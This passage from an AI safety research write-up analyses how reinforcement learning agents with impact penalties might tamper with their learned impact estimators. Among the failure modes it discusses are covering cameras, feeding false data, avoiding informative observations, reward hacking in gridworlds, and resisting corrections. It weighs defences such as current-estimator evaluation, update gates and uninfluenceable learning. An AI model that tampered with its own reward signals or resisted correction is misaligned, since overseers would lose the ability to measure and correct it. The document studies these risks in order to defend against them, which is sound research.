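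Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. For impact estimators, the update-ignoring version looks better during training, because designers expect early estimates to be poor and an agent that defends them could keep them poor. Backups and restricted write access can protect against many accidents without giving the agent a reason to resist its engineers. After checking the estimators, the designers can freeze them, which leaves no planned updates for either kind of agent to consider or ignore.

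### Planners and model-free learners

Everitt and colleagues give pseudo-code for both versions. The update-considering planner works backwards from the last time step. For every state and every setting of the reward parameters, it calculates what an agent with those parameters would do, and uses the results to evaluate the previous time step. It therefore has to predict how the parameters will change. This is easy in the grab example, but an exact calculation would be infeasible with thirty neural networks that learn from every transition.

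The update-ignoring planner only has to predict the states each policy would lead to and add up their scores under the current function. For an impact penalty, the code would copy the estimators when planning begins and use that copy to score the whole plan.

Both versions need a function that the planner can apply to imagined states. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* notes that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows the parameters of its reward function. That could be an obstacle if the rewards come from human judgements, but less so for impact estimators, which are already programs the planner can run. The planner still needs a world model to predict the estimators' inputs.

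Agents that learn without a world model are harder to fit into this scheme. Everitt and colleagues suggest, based partly on Langlois and Everitt's work on overridden actions, that Q-learning may be naturally update-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa naturally update-considering. Being update-ignoring would not make Q-learning safe against estimator tampering, because a Q-learner can still learn to tamper if it can observe the result.

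A model-free learner could come closer to current-estimator evaluation by ignoring the penalties recorded during an episode. Before each update, the training code would recompute the penalties for the whole batch with a single copy of the estimators. If the copy is accurate, taking the master key is worth −0.17 whether the robot tampered first or waited. If the copy is corrupted, taking the key is worth 0.433 in both cases. Recomputing the penalties therefore removes the incentive to tamper, as long as tampering hasn't changed the estimators' inputs. It doesn't prevent the damage from accidental tampering, because a robot trained with a corrupted copy still learns to take the key.

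This proposal for model-free learners is inferred from the planning results and has not been tested experimentally. The closest implementation is the learner that Opryshko and colleagues built for faulty rewards.

### Whether the guarantees hold for estimators

Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is *private*, *uninformative* and *state-based*. A private reward function cannot directly affect the state of the world. This assumption would fail if an agent could change its reward function to convince others that it was inclined to cooperate. If the reward function is uninformative, the reward parameters do not help the agent predict what will happen next once it knows the current state and its action. Without this assumption, an agent might alter its reward function to learn something from the user's reaction. If the reward function is state-based, the score for a future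 moment may depend on the state at that moment, but not on which reward function the agent will have by then.

Their Claim 2 is that, under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal an update-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. According to a footnote, the parameters may still change, as long as any policy that is optimal for the new function is also optimal for the old one. Their Claim 3 is that an update-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function if the function is private and state-based. The function doesn't have to be uninformative, because the agent plans as if it would never see the later versions.

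Every Q-learning update uses the state that followed an action, so the learned value estimates summarise how the world responds to the agent's actions. If the estimate for taking a key rises from 5 to 10, a robot that reads it can infer that the key opens something. According to another footnote, if the diagram includes unknown parameters that govern how the world changes, no arrow may connect them to the reward function in either direction, and the two may not have a common ancestor. An impact estimator conflicts with this requirement because a path runs from those parameters through the observed transitions to $\theta_t$.

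Claim 2 therefore does not carry over to estimators, though this is an inference from the conditions that Everitt and colleagues state. How much it matters in practice depends on what else the agent knows. If the robot stores the same transitions as its estimators and learns from them equally well, it learns nothing new from reading the estimates. But if the estimators also learn from other robots, they may contain information the robot can't get any other way.

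A variation on the grab example with hypothetical numbers shows how this can change an update-considering robot's behaviour. The grab estimate again starts at 5.5 and the no-op estimate at 5. Half of all keys fit a supply cupboard and earn a primary reward of 1, and the rest earn nothing. An update before step 2 will change the grab estimate to 10 if the key fits, or to 4 if it doesn't, because a useless key only occupies the gripper. If the robot blocks the update, it takes the key without knowing whether it fits, for an expected 0.39 at step 1. If it allows the update, it will take only a key that fits. Scored with its current estimators, this is worth $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (1 - 0.067) = 0.42$, so the robot allows the update.

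The extra incentive helps the designers here, but it won't always. A robot that uses its estimators as a source of information might feed them data that help it answer its own questions and neglect the abilities the penalty is supposed to measure.

Claim 3 does appear to carry over, although this too is an inference. Adding a path from the world's parameters to $\theta_2$ creates no path from $\theta_2$ to anything that an update-ignoring agent counts as reward. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the agent's predictive model, which also learns from data. In Claim 9, they state that an update-ignoring agent whose rewards depend on its beliefs has no instrumental goal to influence this model. They require a fixed reward function, a private model, and an agent designed to assume that its later selves will not use the later model as a source of information about the world.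 For a learned estimator, the agent would need to make the same assumption about the estimator's later versions.

The other two conditions are easy to break by accident. If engineers take a robot off the warehouse floor whenever its registered penalties look high, the estimators affect what happens to the robot, so they are not private. Even an update-ignoring robot could then gain by corrupting them. The state-based condition fails if the planner scores a future step with the encoder it expects to have by then, or if the code divides each penalty by a running average of penalties that later estimators will produce. When the planner copies the estimators, it should copy the encoder and any such averages too.

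### Tampering with the inputs

Scoring future actions with the current estimators protects only the function that computes the penalty. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that their chess agent might leave its utility function alone and still alter the chessboard program that supplies the function's input. Similarly, a robot could plan to cover a camera just before it takes the key, expecting its current estimators to receive a blank image and register no impact.

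One response is to compute the penalty from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from raw observations. Hibbard gives an example in which an agent earns utility for correctly guessing the next value of a changing variable. The agent can feed itself fake observations, but its utility depends on the variable in its world model. It doesn't fake them because it would then lose track of the variable, and its average utility would fall from 0.875 to 0.5.

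This argument is weaker for an impact penalty because Hibbard's agent benefits from accurate beliefs, while a penalised agent may benefit from vague ones, like the robot that leaves the label on a sealed crate unscanned. Averaging the absolute changes removes that incentive, but current-estimator evaluation does not. The current estimators can already use the label as an input, so an agent foresees a higher penalty after scanning whether or not it scores future actions with them.

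If scanning instead changed the estimator's parameters, an update-considering robot would still avoid the scan, because its later self would leave the crate closed, but an update-ignoring robot would be indifferent to scanning. An auditor therefore needs to know whether new information reaches the penalty through the estimator's inputs or through its training.

### Turner's comments on the fix

Turner came close to this subject twice in online discussions of impact penalties. The first was about a variant of AUP that penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve its own primary reward. A reader asked what would stop the agent from interfering with the measurement, for instance by passing its power to a subagent. Turner thought the agent might instead build a device to check whether it was following its inaction policy, but expected that some equation would handle such cases. Turner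 compared the problem to "the easy problem of wireheading", in which designers keep patching a bad design, and wrote that the fix there is to evaluate future consequences with the current utility function.

The comparison fits estimator tampering better than it fits the use of a subagent or a detecting device. Either of these would lower the true penalty itself, so scoring the plan with accurate current estimators changes nothing.

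In a later discussion, a reader raised the open problem that an agent can lower its AUP penalty by restricting its own future behaviour. The reader suspected the cause was a formal model that treats the agent as separate from its environment. Turner found this plausible, and thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution. The reader then asked what would stop a very powerful agent from reprogramming itself to avoid the penalty. Turner replied that it depended on how the formal model represented the reprogramming. If the model left it out, an agent following the optimal policy could not predict any benefit from reprogramming itself and would not do it. If the model included it, Turner did not know whether the agent would do it, but said it might.

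Current-estimator evaluation partly answers the case that Turner left open, in which an agent understands how to reprogram its estimators. Such an agent gains nothing directly by making them report less impact, because it won't use the altered versions to score its present plan. But an agent that sees no benefit in modifying itself may also see no harm in it, and can do so by accident, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed for ignorant agents. An update-considering agent may also reprogram itself to stop the estimators from improving.

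### Power that the current estimators cannot register

An agent that relies on its current estimators is subject to their errors. Suppose the robot repeats the grab task many times and its estimator starts with a value of 5 for both the key and the no-op, because it has no data on what the key can do. The calculated penalty is zero, so the robot takes the key. If it then tries the doors and the estimator receives a target of 10, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the estimate for the key to 7.5. The reward for taking the key is still 0.165, so the robot takes it again, and the estimate rises to 8.75. The third time, the reward is slightly negative and the robot does not take it.

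It may be tolerable for the robot to take the key twice against people's wishes if someone collects it after each episode. But if taking the key once gives the robot lasting access to the building, training corrects the estimator too late to prevent this. The robot has not tampered with anything in this example, and it would have made the same mistake under either version of current-estimator evaluation.

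The agent's world model may even contain the missing information. Suppose a planner has learned from a manual that the key opens every door, but its estimators have never trained on that fact. A standard agent that predicted its own updates might foresee that the penalty would rise before step 2 and drop its plan to take the key. An agent with current-estimator evaluation leaves that prediction out of its scores by design. It will notice the higher penalty when it plans again, but by then it may have made a commitment it cannot undo, such as ordering a copy of the key.

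Designers can make early errors less dangerous by starting the estimators with values that make untried actions look high-impact. But the robot then avoids those actions and collects no data about them, so the estimates may stay too high. A robot that ignores future updates when it plans won't resist a correction, but it also assigns no value to producing one. The missing data has to come from another policy or from deliberate exploration.

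## Screening each update before the agent learns from it

Current-estimator evaluation changes how an agent scores its plans, but false data can still reach the estimators and lower the penalty the next time the agent plans. An *update gate* admits or rejects each piece of training data before the agent learns from it. Opryshko and colleagues built one, called Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), to stop agents from learning to exploit faulty rewards, and it worked well in their experiments. The same rule would protect an accurate impact estimator from false data, but it would also block valid corrections to an estimator that is wrong.

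### How the gate works

MCVL is a wrapper around an ordinary off-policy learner. When a new transition arrives, the training code puts it through three steps before storing it:

1. It copies the agent's networks twice and trains both copies for the same number of updates. One copy learns from the replay buffer alone, the other from the buffer and the new transition.
2. It runs the two resulting policies in a model of the environment, from the same starting states, and scores them.
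3. It stores the transition only if the policy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the transition and resets the environment.

The score comes from two functions that the agent has already learned: a reward model $\hat R$, which predicts the observed reward for each state and action, and a Q-function $\hat Q$. For a simulated run of $n$ steps, the score is

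$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n,a_n).$$

The code averages this over several runs. Both functions keep learning between comparisons but stay frozen during each one, so the new transition can change how a policy behaves but not how the gate scores that behaviour.

In a gridworld called Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5 each time the agent steps on it. An agent that keeps returning to that cell pushes the box down. Opryshko and colleagues first trained the agent in a version without the faulty reward, so its reward model was not trained on the bonus. When the agent later found the cell, the copy trained on that transition kept returning to it. The frozen reward model assigned no reward for this, so the copy's score fell and the gate rejected the transition. In a control version where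 the agent could collect the 5 without disturbing the box, the gate admitted every transition and the agent learned the best policy.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy before and after a single gradient step, but this did not reliably prevent reward hacking. One step barely changes what the agent does, so the two scores are almost equal. The policy changes only once the Q-function has begun to assign the exploit a higher value than the alternatives, and by then the scoring functions do too. The forecast has to run long enough for a transition to change the copy's behaviour while the live networks still hold the old values. The researchers used 500 updates in Box Moving and 5,000 in most of the other gridworlds.

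Work on ordinary training also supports looking beyond the next update. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how removing one sample would change an agent after further rounds of PPO. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, some samples that looked harmful within a single round were useful over a longer period, and vice versa.

Both copies normally learn from the existing buffer, so the forecasts leave out the different data that a changed policy would collect. Liu and colleagues found that accounting for such changes hardly improved their estimates. On a simulated ant, the correlation with the measured effect of removing data was 0.192 when they included the changes and 0.191 when they did not. That test covered two rounds of ordinary training, though, and an exploit may work by changing what the agent later experiences. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, Opryshko and colleagues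 found that the gate was more reliable when the copies could collect new simulated data during the forecast.

### What the guarantee promises

Suppose the gate's score for every relevant policy is within $\epsilon$ of that policy's true return, which is its return under the reward the designers intended. Opryshko and colleagues prove that the gate then rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. The bound is $2\epsilon$ because, at worst, one policy's score is too high by $\epsilon$ and the other's is too low by $\epsilon$.

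They also show where $\epsilon$ comes from. If the reward model is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$ and the Q-function by at most $\epsilon_Q$, and the simulation is exact, then

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q.$$

With their usual gridworld settings, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, this is about $15.7\,\epsilon_R + 0.21\,\epsilon_Q$. If the reward model is off by 0.01 and the Q-function by 0.5, $\epsilon$ is about 0.26, and the guarantee covers only changes in return larger than about 0.53. The gate should usually do better than this, because it evaluates both policies with the same frozen functions and many of the errors cancel.

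The guarantee applies to one transition at a time, so an agent can still lose a little with each of many admitted transitions. It also gives no way to find out how large $\epsilon$ is.

### Results on faulty rewards

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three robot-control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They used double deep Q-learning in the gridworlds and TD3, a related algorithm for continuous movements, in MuJoCo. Each task let the agent earn reward without doing what the designers wanted. They compared MCVL both with the same learner without a gate and with an "Oracle" that trained on the true reward, using 10 random seeds for each.

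In all seven tasks, MCVL ended with true performance comparable to the Oracle's, while the ungated learners came to exploit the faulty rewards. In three of the gridworlds, MCVL also reached good performance sooner than the Oracle. The researchers suspect that rejecting transitions that would cause large early changes in behaviour let the agent learn in an easier order.

To find out how much the gate itself contributed, they removed it and froze the reward model after pretraining. The agent kept learning, but from the frozen model's predicted rewards instead of the observed ones.

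| Task | How the agent can earn unintended reward | Did a frozen reward model match the Oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | a faulty cell pays 5 | yes |
| Absent Supervisor | a forbidden shortcut costs nothing when no supervisor is present | no |
| Tomato Watering | a bucket makes every tomato look watered | no |
| Rocks and Diamonds | a switch makes rocks pay 10 | yes |
| Reacher | holding a robot arm in one small region pays 50 | yes |
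| Ant | heavy footfalls at speed inflate a sensor reading | yes |
| HalfCheetah | running fast with a lowered front end inflates a sensor reading | yes |

The simpler method therefore sufficed in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, however, 9 of the simpler method's 10 runs ended below the worst Oracle run, while MCVL matched the Oracle. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model until the predicted return was far above anything achievable and true performance collapsed. A policy could exploit the frozen auxiliary network in SafeLife in the same way.

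Tomato Watering is weaker evidence for the gate. MCVL succeeded there only because the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. If the simulator had reproduced the agent's false observations, standing in the bucket would have looked like successful watering. The frozen-model agent had no such help, and the researchers say this comparison can't be made fair. They showed that a learned simulator was good enough in Box Moving, but they used the true dynamics to score policies in the remaining tasks.

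The method also depends on pretraining on data without exploits. In Box Moving, MCVL without pretraining did no better than the ungated learner. With 100 pretraining steps some runs avoided the exploit, and with 300 all of them did, although most had not yet found the best policy for the safe version of the task. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this data after removing the opportunity to exploit the reward. In MuJoCo, they collected it by running a random policy in the full environment, since it was unlikely to find the exploit by chance.

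Small differences between pretraining and the real task could weaken the gate. In Absent Supervisor, increasing the number of supervisors from 1 to 10 changed only the visuals, but it made detection less consistent because the reward model's predictions became unreliable. Removing two walls after pretraining had a similar effect.

With the default gridworld settings, each check takes 10,000 extra training updates and 1,200 simulated steps. To save time, the code checks a transition only when the observed reward differs noticeably from the predicted one. Even so, training took 1.8 times as long as without the gate in Reacher, 3.0 times in Ant and 4.2 times in HalfCheetah.

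Discarding every transition with a surprising reward required no forecasts, but it also threw out useful information, and the agent never reached the best performance. The researchers also tried keeping the transitions that the gate rejected and giving them a large negative reward. This made later checks less reliable because the copies learned from those punishments to avoid the exploit, so the forecasts no longer showed what a new exploitative transition would do.

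### The gate applied to impact estimators

Nobody appears to have tested an update gate on an impact penalty. Adapting MCVL would require at least two changes. The forecast has to train copies of the impact estimators along with the policy, because false data lowers the penalty through them. The score also has to subtract the penalty that the current estimators give:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big[\hat R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda P(s_t,a_t;\theta_k)\big] + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n,a_n).$$

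Here $\hat R$ predicts the primary reward, $\theta_k$ are the estimators' parameters when the transition arrives, and $\hat Q$ is the penalised Q-function.

In the grab example, the penalised reward for taking the key is −0.17 when the estimates are accurate. A false transition would cut the estimate for the key from 10 to 5.5. The copy that learns from this transition takes the key, which scores −0.17 under the current estimators. The copy that doesn't learn from it leaves the key alone and scores 0, so the gate rejects the transition, as the designers would want.

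Suppose the estimate starts at 5.5 and an honest correction would raise it to 10. The copy that learns from the correction leaves the key alone and scores 0, while the other copy takes the key and scores 0.433, so the gate rejects the correction and the robot keeps taking the key.

| Estimate for the key | True value | Estimate after learning | Score with the new data | Score without it | Gate's decision | Decision the designers want |
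|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 | −0.17 | 0 | reject | reject |
| 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.433 | reject | admit |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | −0.17 | 0 | reject | admit |

The third case is a legitimate correction to an estimate that was too strict. The gate compares exactly the same numbers as in the first case, so no adjustment to the comparison could separate the two cases. Separating them would require evidence about the key's true value.

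This problem extends beyond the grab example. Suppose a transition affects only the estimators, and that without it the agent would learn the best policy by its current estimators. Since no other policy can score higher, the gate will admit the transition only if the resulting policy scores equally well. It therefore blocks any correction that would lead the agent to do something its current estimators score lower. An update-considering agent has a reason to resist the same corrections, and here the training code would block them for it. The problem is less severe for rewards, because many transitions teach the agent a better way to earn a reward it already values, such as a shorter route, and the gate admits those.

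Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated evaluator can "entrench bad preferences", and that the gate won't reject an exploit that the reward model has already learned to value. Their example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to keep collecting boosts instead of finishing the course. If the robot's impact estimator undervalues the key, the gate likewise won't stop the robot from learning to take it, because the evaluator already rates taking the key as acceptable.

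The guarantee still holds in this case, but it is too loose to help. With the estimate at 5.5, the score for taking the key is too high by 0.603, so $2\epsilon$ is about 1.2, while the rejected correction would have raised the true return by only 0.17, from −0.17 to 0.

A gate can even be worse than no gate. Without one, a robot that repeats the grab task with an initial estimate of 5 for the key stops taking it after two corrections. A gate that forecasts a single update accepts the first correction, to 7.5, because the robot would take the key either way. It rejects the second because that correction would stop the robot from taking the key. The estimate stays at 7.5, and the robot takes the key in every episode. A longer forecast would block the first correction as well.

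The length of the forecast also affects whether the gate rejects false data. Suppose the estimates are accurate, the learning rate is 0.05, and the only data about the key in the forecast is a false transition with a target of 1, which the copy learns from at every update. If the forecast runs for one or two updates, the copy still leaves the key alone, so the scores are equal and the gate admits the transition. If it runs for 3 to 68 updates, the copy takes the key and the gate rejects the transition. In a longer forecast, the estimate falls so low that taking the key registers as a large loss of ability, so the copy leaves the key alone and the gate admits the transition. MCVL's forecasts ran for hundreds or thousands of updates, but honest records of the key in the buffer would stop the estimate from falling so far. A designer could also score the copies at several points during the forecast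 and reject the transition if any comparison fails.

The rule for deciding when to run a check would also need to change. A false transition may come with an ordinary primary reward and affect the agent's return only later, through the penalty, so the rule should depend on how much a transition would change the impact estimates. The gate can't check data that never arrives, so it doesn't protect against a robot that avoids learning what a forklift key is for.

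Safe pretraining data is also harder to obtain for an impact estimator, because it needs examples of the powerful actions that designers would rather keep out of the data. The agent can still learn the intended task in Box Moving when the faulty cell is removed, but removing the key from the warehouse would leave the estimator with no data about the key. Random behaviour has the same drawback. It was useful in MuJoCo because it rarely found the exploit, but a random policy would also rarely find the key and carry it to the right doors.

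As in Tomato Watering, the simulator also must not reproduce the agent's false observations. If it predicts only what the robot's camera will show, a policy that covers the camera will seem to have no impact. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which proposes an objective based on measures of human power, raises a similar concern about learned world models. It suggests that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and hence "wishful thinking", though it reports no test of this.

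### Changing the rule

Loosening the gate so that it rejects a transition only when the score falls by more than some margin doesn't help in the grab example. The false transition lowers the score by 0.17 and the honest correction lowers it by 0.433, so any margin wide enough to admit the correction would also admit the false data. Moderate filtering can still work better in ordinary training. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) reports that removing every record with a negative estimated influence was often worse than removing only some of them, probably because the effects of individual records don't simply add up.

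Designers could instead admit all data that raises the penalty and screen only data that lowers it. This lets the genuine correction through and still blocks the false transition. A robot trying to reduce its penalty would gain little from the exemption.

The drawback is excessive caution. Suppose an action earns a reward of 0.5 and has no effect on the robot's abilities, so its true auxiliary value is 5, the same as the no-op's. A noisy sensor produces targets of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the learning rate is 0.5. If the first two targets are the same, which happens half the time, the estimate moves to 8.75 or 1.25. Either way, the penalised reward is just below zero and the robot stops taking the action. Later data could correct the estimate, but that data would lower the penalty and change the robot's behaviour, so the gate rejects it and the harmless action stays permanently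 off limits. As such errors build up, the robot may do very little. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* found that an agent stopped moving entirely when the penalty weight was too high, and inflated impact estimates could have the same effect.

The exemption is also hard to define, because one transition can raise some penalties and lower others. Raising the no-op estimate from 5 to 9.5 makes taking the key look almost harmless, but it also makes an action with a value of 5 look damaging. If a transition qualifies by raising any one penalty, this false update is exempt. If it must not lower any penalty, many accurate corrections to the no-op estimate will not qualify.

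A gentler version would learn from all the data but more slowly from data that lowers the penalty. Hysteretic Q-learning, a method for teams of cooperating agents, similarly uses a higher learning rate for updates that raise a Q-value than for those that lower it. Suppose the robot has the same noisy sensor and learns at a rate of 0.05 from data that raises the penalty and 0.01 from data that lowers it. An estimate that starts above 5 would settle near 8.3, where the two kinds of update balance. The robot could still take the action, but for a reward of about 0.05 instead of 0.5. Slower learning would also only delay the effect of false data, so a robot that kept tampering could still lower its penalty.

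Research has found related problems with these methods. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that hysteretic learners still tend towards poor policies when random rewards are misleading. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that favouring upward updates can worsen the overestimation that already affects Q-learning with neural networks. Neither paper studies impact penalties, but large impact estimators would also be neural networks.

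The designers could also judge new data by whether it makes the estimators more accurate. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes an early defence for spam filters that measured how each training example affected the filter's accuracy and discarded the harmful ones. The robot's designers could similarly keep a few trusted records of what happens after it takes the key. The false transition would increase the estimator's error on those records from 0 to 4.5, and the honest correction would reduce it from 4.5 to 0, so the test would correctly reject the first and accept the second. However, the spam-filter defence needed a lot of computation and could overfit when there was little data. The designers would also need trusted records of every action that matters, and if they had those, they could train the estimators on them directly.

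Designers could also exempt their own corrections from the gate and screen only data that the agent collected. This would require that the agent have no reason to interfere with the channel that carries the corrections. Hudson (2025) proposes a way to arrange this in *Corrigibility Transformation*. The agent can refuse any update without penalty, but its reward for each action is the value that action would have if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. It therefore earns slightly more by accepting updates than by blocking them. In the grab example with an estimate of 5.5, waiting is worth 0.39 if the robot refuses the correction and 0.39 plus the bonus if it accepts, so it accepts.

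Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, this change does not reduce the agent's performance on its original goal before an update arrives, and finds that it works in gridworlds. The change gives the agent a reason to accept any update that comes through the designated channel, even an incorrect one. The designers would have to keep false data out of that channel and notice the errors that need correcting.

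Whatever rule they use, designers could keep rejected transitions for inspection instead of deleting them. Under the original rule, the gate rejects a transition only if learning from it is forecast to change the agent's behaviour. In the grab example, an engineer who saw the gate repeatedly reject reports of opened doors could check what the key does. Inspection would take staff time, and a noisy gate would produce many false alarms, but it would at least reveal that the gate was preventing the correction of a bad estimate.

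## Training the estimators on data the agent cannot steer

An update gate has to judge data that the agent has already influenced. Designers can avoid that task by training the estimators only on data the agent can't influence. This removes the path in the causal diagram from the agent's actions to the estimators' parameters, so the agent can't lower its penalty by supplying false data or by avoiding informative situations. But the estimators can then learn only from the remaining data, which may contain little about the most powerful actions.

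A language model's behaviour can also affect the data used to train it. In iterative reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model against a reward model that predicts people's ratings, then update the reward model with ratings of the trained model's answers. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) argues that this can reinforce an unwanted habit, such as promoting a brand, if the habit tends to occur in good answers. This can happen even if the language model has no information about its training.

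### Uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while they pursue it. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. A banker's reward is easier to earn. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that the child cannot change.

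A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if each possible environment $\mu$ fixes the probability of each reward function $R$, and the agent's history $h$ of actions and observations matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same under every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward function if the set of possible environments is large enough. Everitt and colleagues use the word "uninfluenceable" for the weaker property.

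An agent can manipulate an unriggable process without changing any average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it earns 1 if it loses. Either way, the agent has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward. An auditor who checks only that estimates are right on average could miss a similar swap between two estimates.

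Riggable learning can also be wasteful. In the grab example, suppose that tampering reduces the robot's return by 0.3. The robot would still tamper and then take the key, because that earns 0.09 and leaving the key alone earns 0. But waiting and then taking the key would score 0.3 more under both the accurate and the corrupted estimates. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if, after some relabelling of the reward functions it can learn, the best policy gives up reward in this way under all of them.

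They also trained Q-learning agents on a gridworld version of the career example. Money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step cost 0.1. The mother's answer was defined as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent never asked. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely, so it took the money, expecting a reward of 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father, who was closer, and averaged 2.45 while expecting 5.2. Agents with an uninfluenceable version of the same learning process earned 0.9 in the first case and 5.0 in the second. The agent that never asked resembles a robot that avoids finding out what a forklift key does.

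### Learning a fact about the world

Reward learning is used to find out what people want, whereas an impact estimator predicts how well the agent could do on each auxiliary reward. Once the designers have chosen the auxiliary rewards, the environment and the agent's abilities determine the correct predictions. For example, whether a master key opens a door doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. An uninfluenceable process needs a rule that maps environments to correct answers, and calculating exact Q-values already provides one.

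Everitt and colleagues describe a method called direct learning, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden quantity and uses data only as evidence about it. In their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user's corrections visits the user as soon as possible, and it ignores sources that it knows to be unreliable. For an impact estimator, the equivalent is to average the exact Q-values over the environments that remain possible:

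$$\hat Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{\mu} P(\mu \mid h)\,Q_i^{\mu}(s,a).$$

Ordinary Q-learning treats every stored transition as accurate, so one false record could corrupt the grab estimate. A direct learner with a model of how cameras work would not change its estimate after the agent covered a camera, because a covered camera gives a black image regardless of what the key can do.

This method has an advantage for abilities over preferences, because the agent can test some of the assumptions it is given. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers must specify how the user's data relate to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and can't learn the relationship. If they specify it wrongly, the agent may dismiss a correct update as uninformative. With a model of keys and doors, the robot can test the predictions by trying a door. The model's assumptions about faulty sensors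 are harder to test because the robot would need another sensor.

Everitt and colleagues' Claim 4 is that the only instrumental goal a direct learner can have for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward. One condition of the claim is that the hidden quantity must not affect how the world changes. Abilities fail this condition because they depend on the same facts as the transitions. The rest of the argument still seems to hold: the data influence reward only through the agent's own choices, so the agent has no reason to falsify the data. But it may prefer data that help with its primary task to data about its abilities. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent may seek information by undesirable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

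A penalty can be influenceable even when it is computed from uninfluenceable estimates. In the crate example, scanning the label doesn't change the average estimate, so the estimate is unriggable, but scanning still raises the penalty. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this problem because it treats the true penalty, rather than each Q-value, as the hidden quantity.

Exact direct learning is infeasible for most robots because it requires assigning a probability to every possible environment and fully solving each one for every auxiliary reward.

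### Data from a safe policy

Armstrong and colleagues give a construction that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could then write the reward function itself. If the designers instead tell it to maximise the reward function someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because doing so provides no information about what would have happened without it.

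Everitt and colleagues express the same idea with a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, which the designers choose to influence the learning process as little as possible. The agent need not follow $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, but it pursues the reward function that would have resulted if $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ had chosen the actions. In rocks and diamonds, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ might walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have asked for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. They claim (Claim 5) that the only instrumental goal the agent can have for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about this counterfactual one.

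For impact estimators, the corresponding parameters $\theta$ have the distribution

$$P(\theta \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi^{\text{safe}}, \mu)\,P(\theta \mid h),$$

which depends on the environment and the safe policy but not on the agent's behaviour. The learning rule inside it can be ordinary Q-learning, so designers don't have to solve every possible environment. The agent still needs a causal model that can predict what the safe policy would have experienced.

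The simplest way to find out what a safe policy would have experienced is to run it. The designers could let a separate policy drive the robot for a month, train the estimators on the records and then freeze them before the penalised agent starts. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* used such a schedule in SafeLife. A separate policy protects the data less well if it shares a warehouse with the penalised agent, because the agent could hide the forklift key before each collection run. The records would then accurately show that nobody can drive the forklift. To prevent this, the designers would have to collect the data before the agent starts or somewhere it can't reach.

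Independent sources of data can provide another safeguard. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) note that an ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a fault in the shower gives a cleaning robot the maximum reward, the robot gets no evidence from other states that the reward is wrong. They call learning *decoupled* if the agent can also learn about a state from other states. If at most $q$ states give corrupt information, the agent can recover a state's true reward by observing it from more than $2q$ states, because most of those observations will be correct. One trustworthy state is also enough if the designers know which one it is. They also prove that if corruption is unlimited, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward, to less than half of the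 worst possible regret.

Designers could apply the same rule to estimators by taking the median of their outputs. If the grab estimates from three warehouses are 10, 10 and 5.5, and at most one can be corrupt, the median of 10 is correct. The rule fails if one faulty camera model or one shared disk can corrupt all three.

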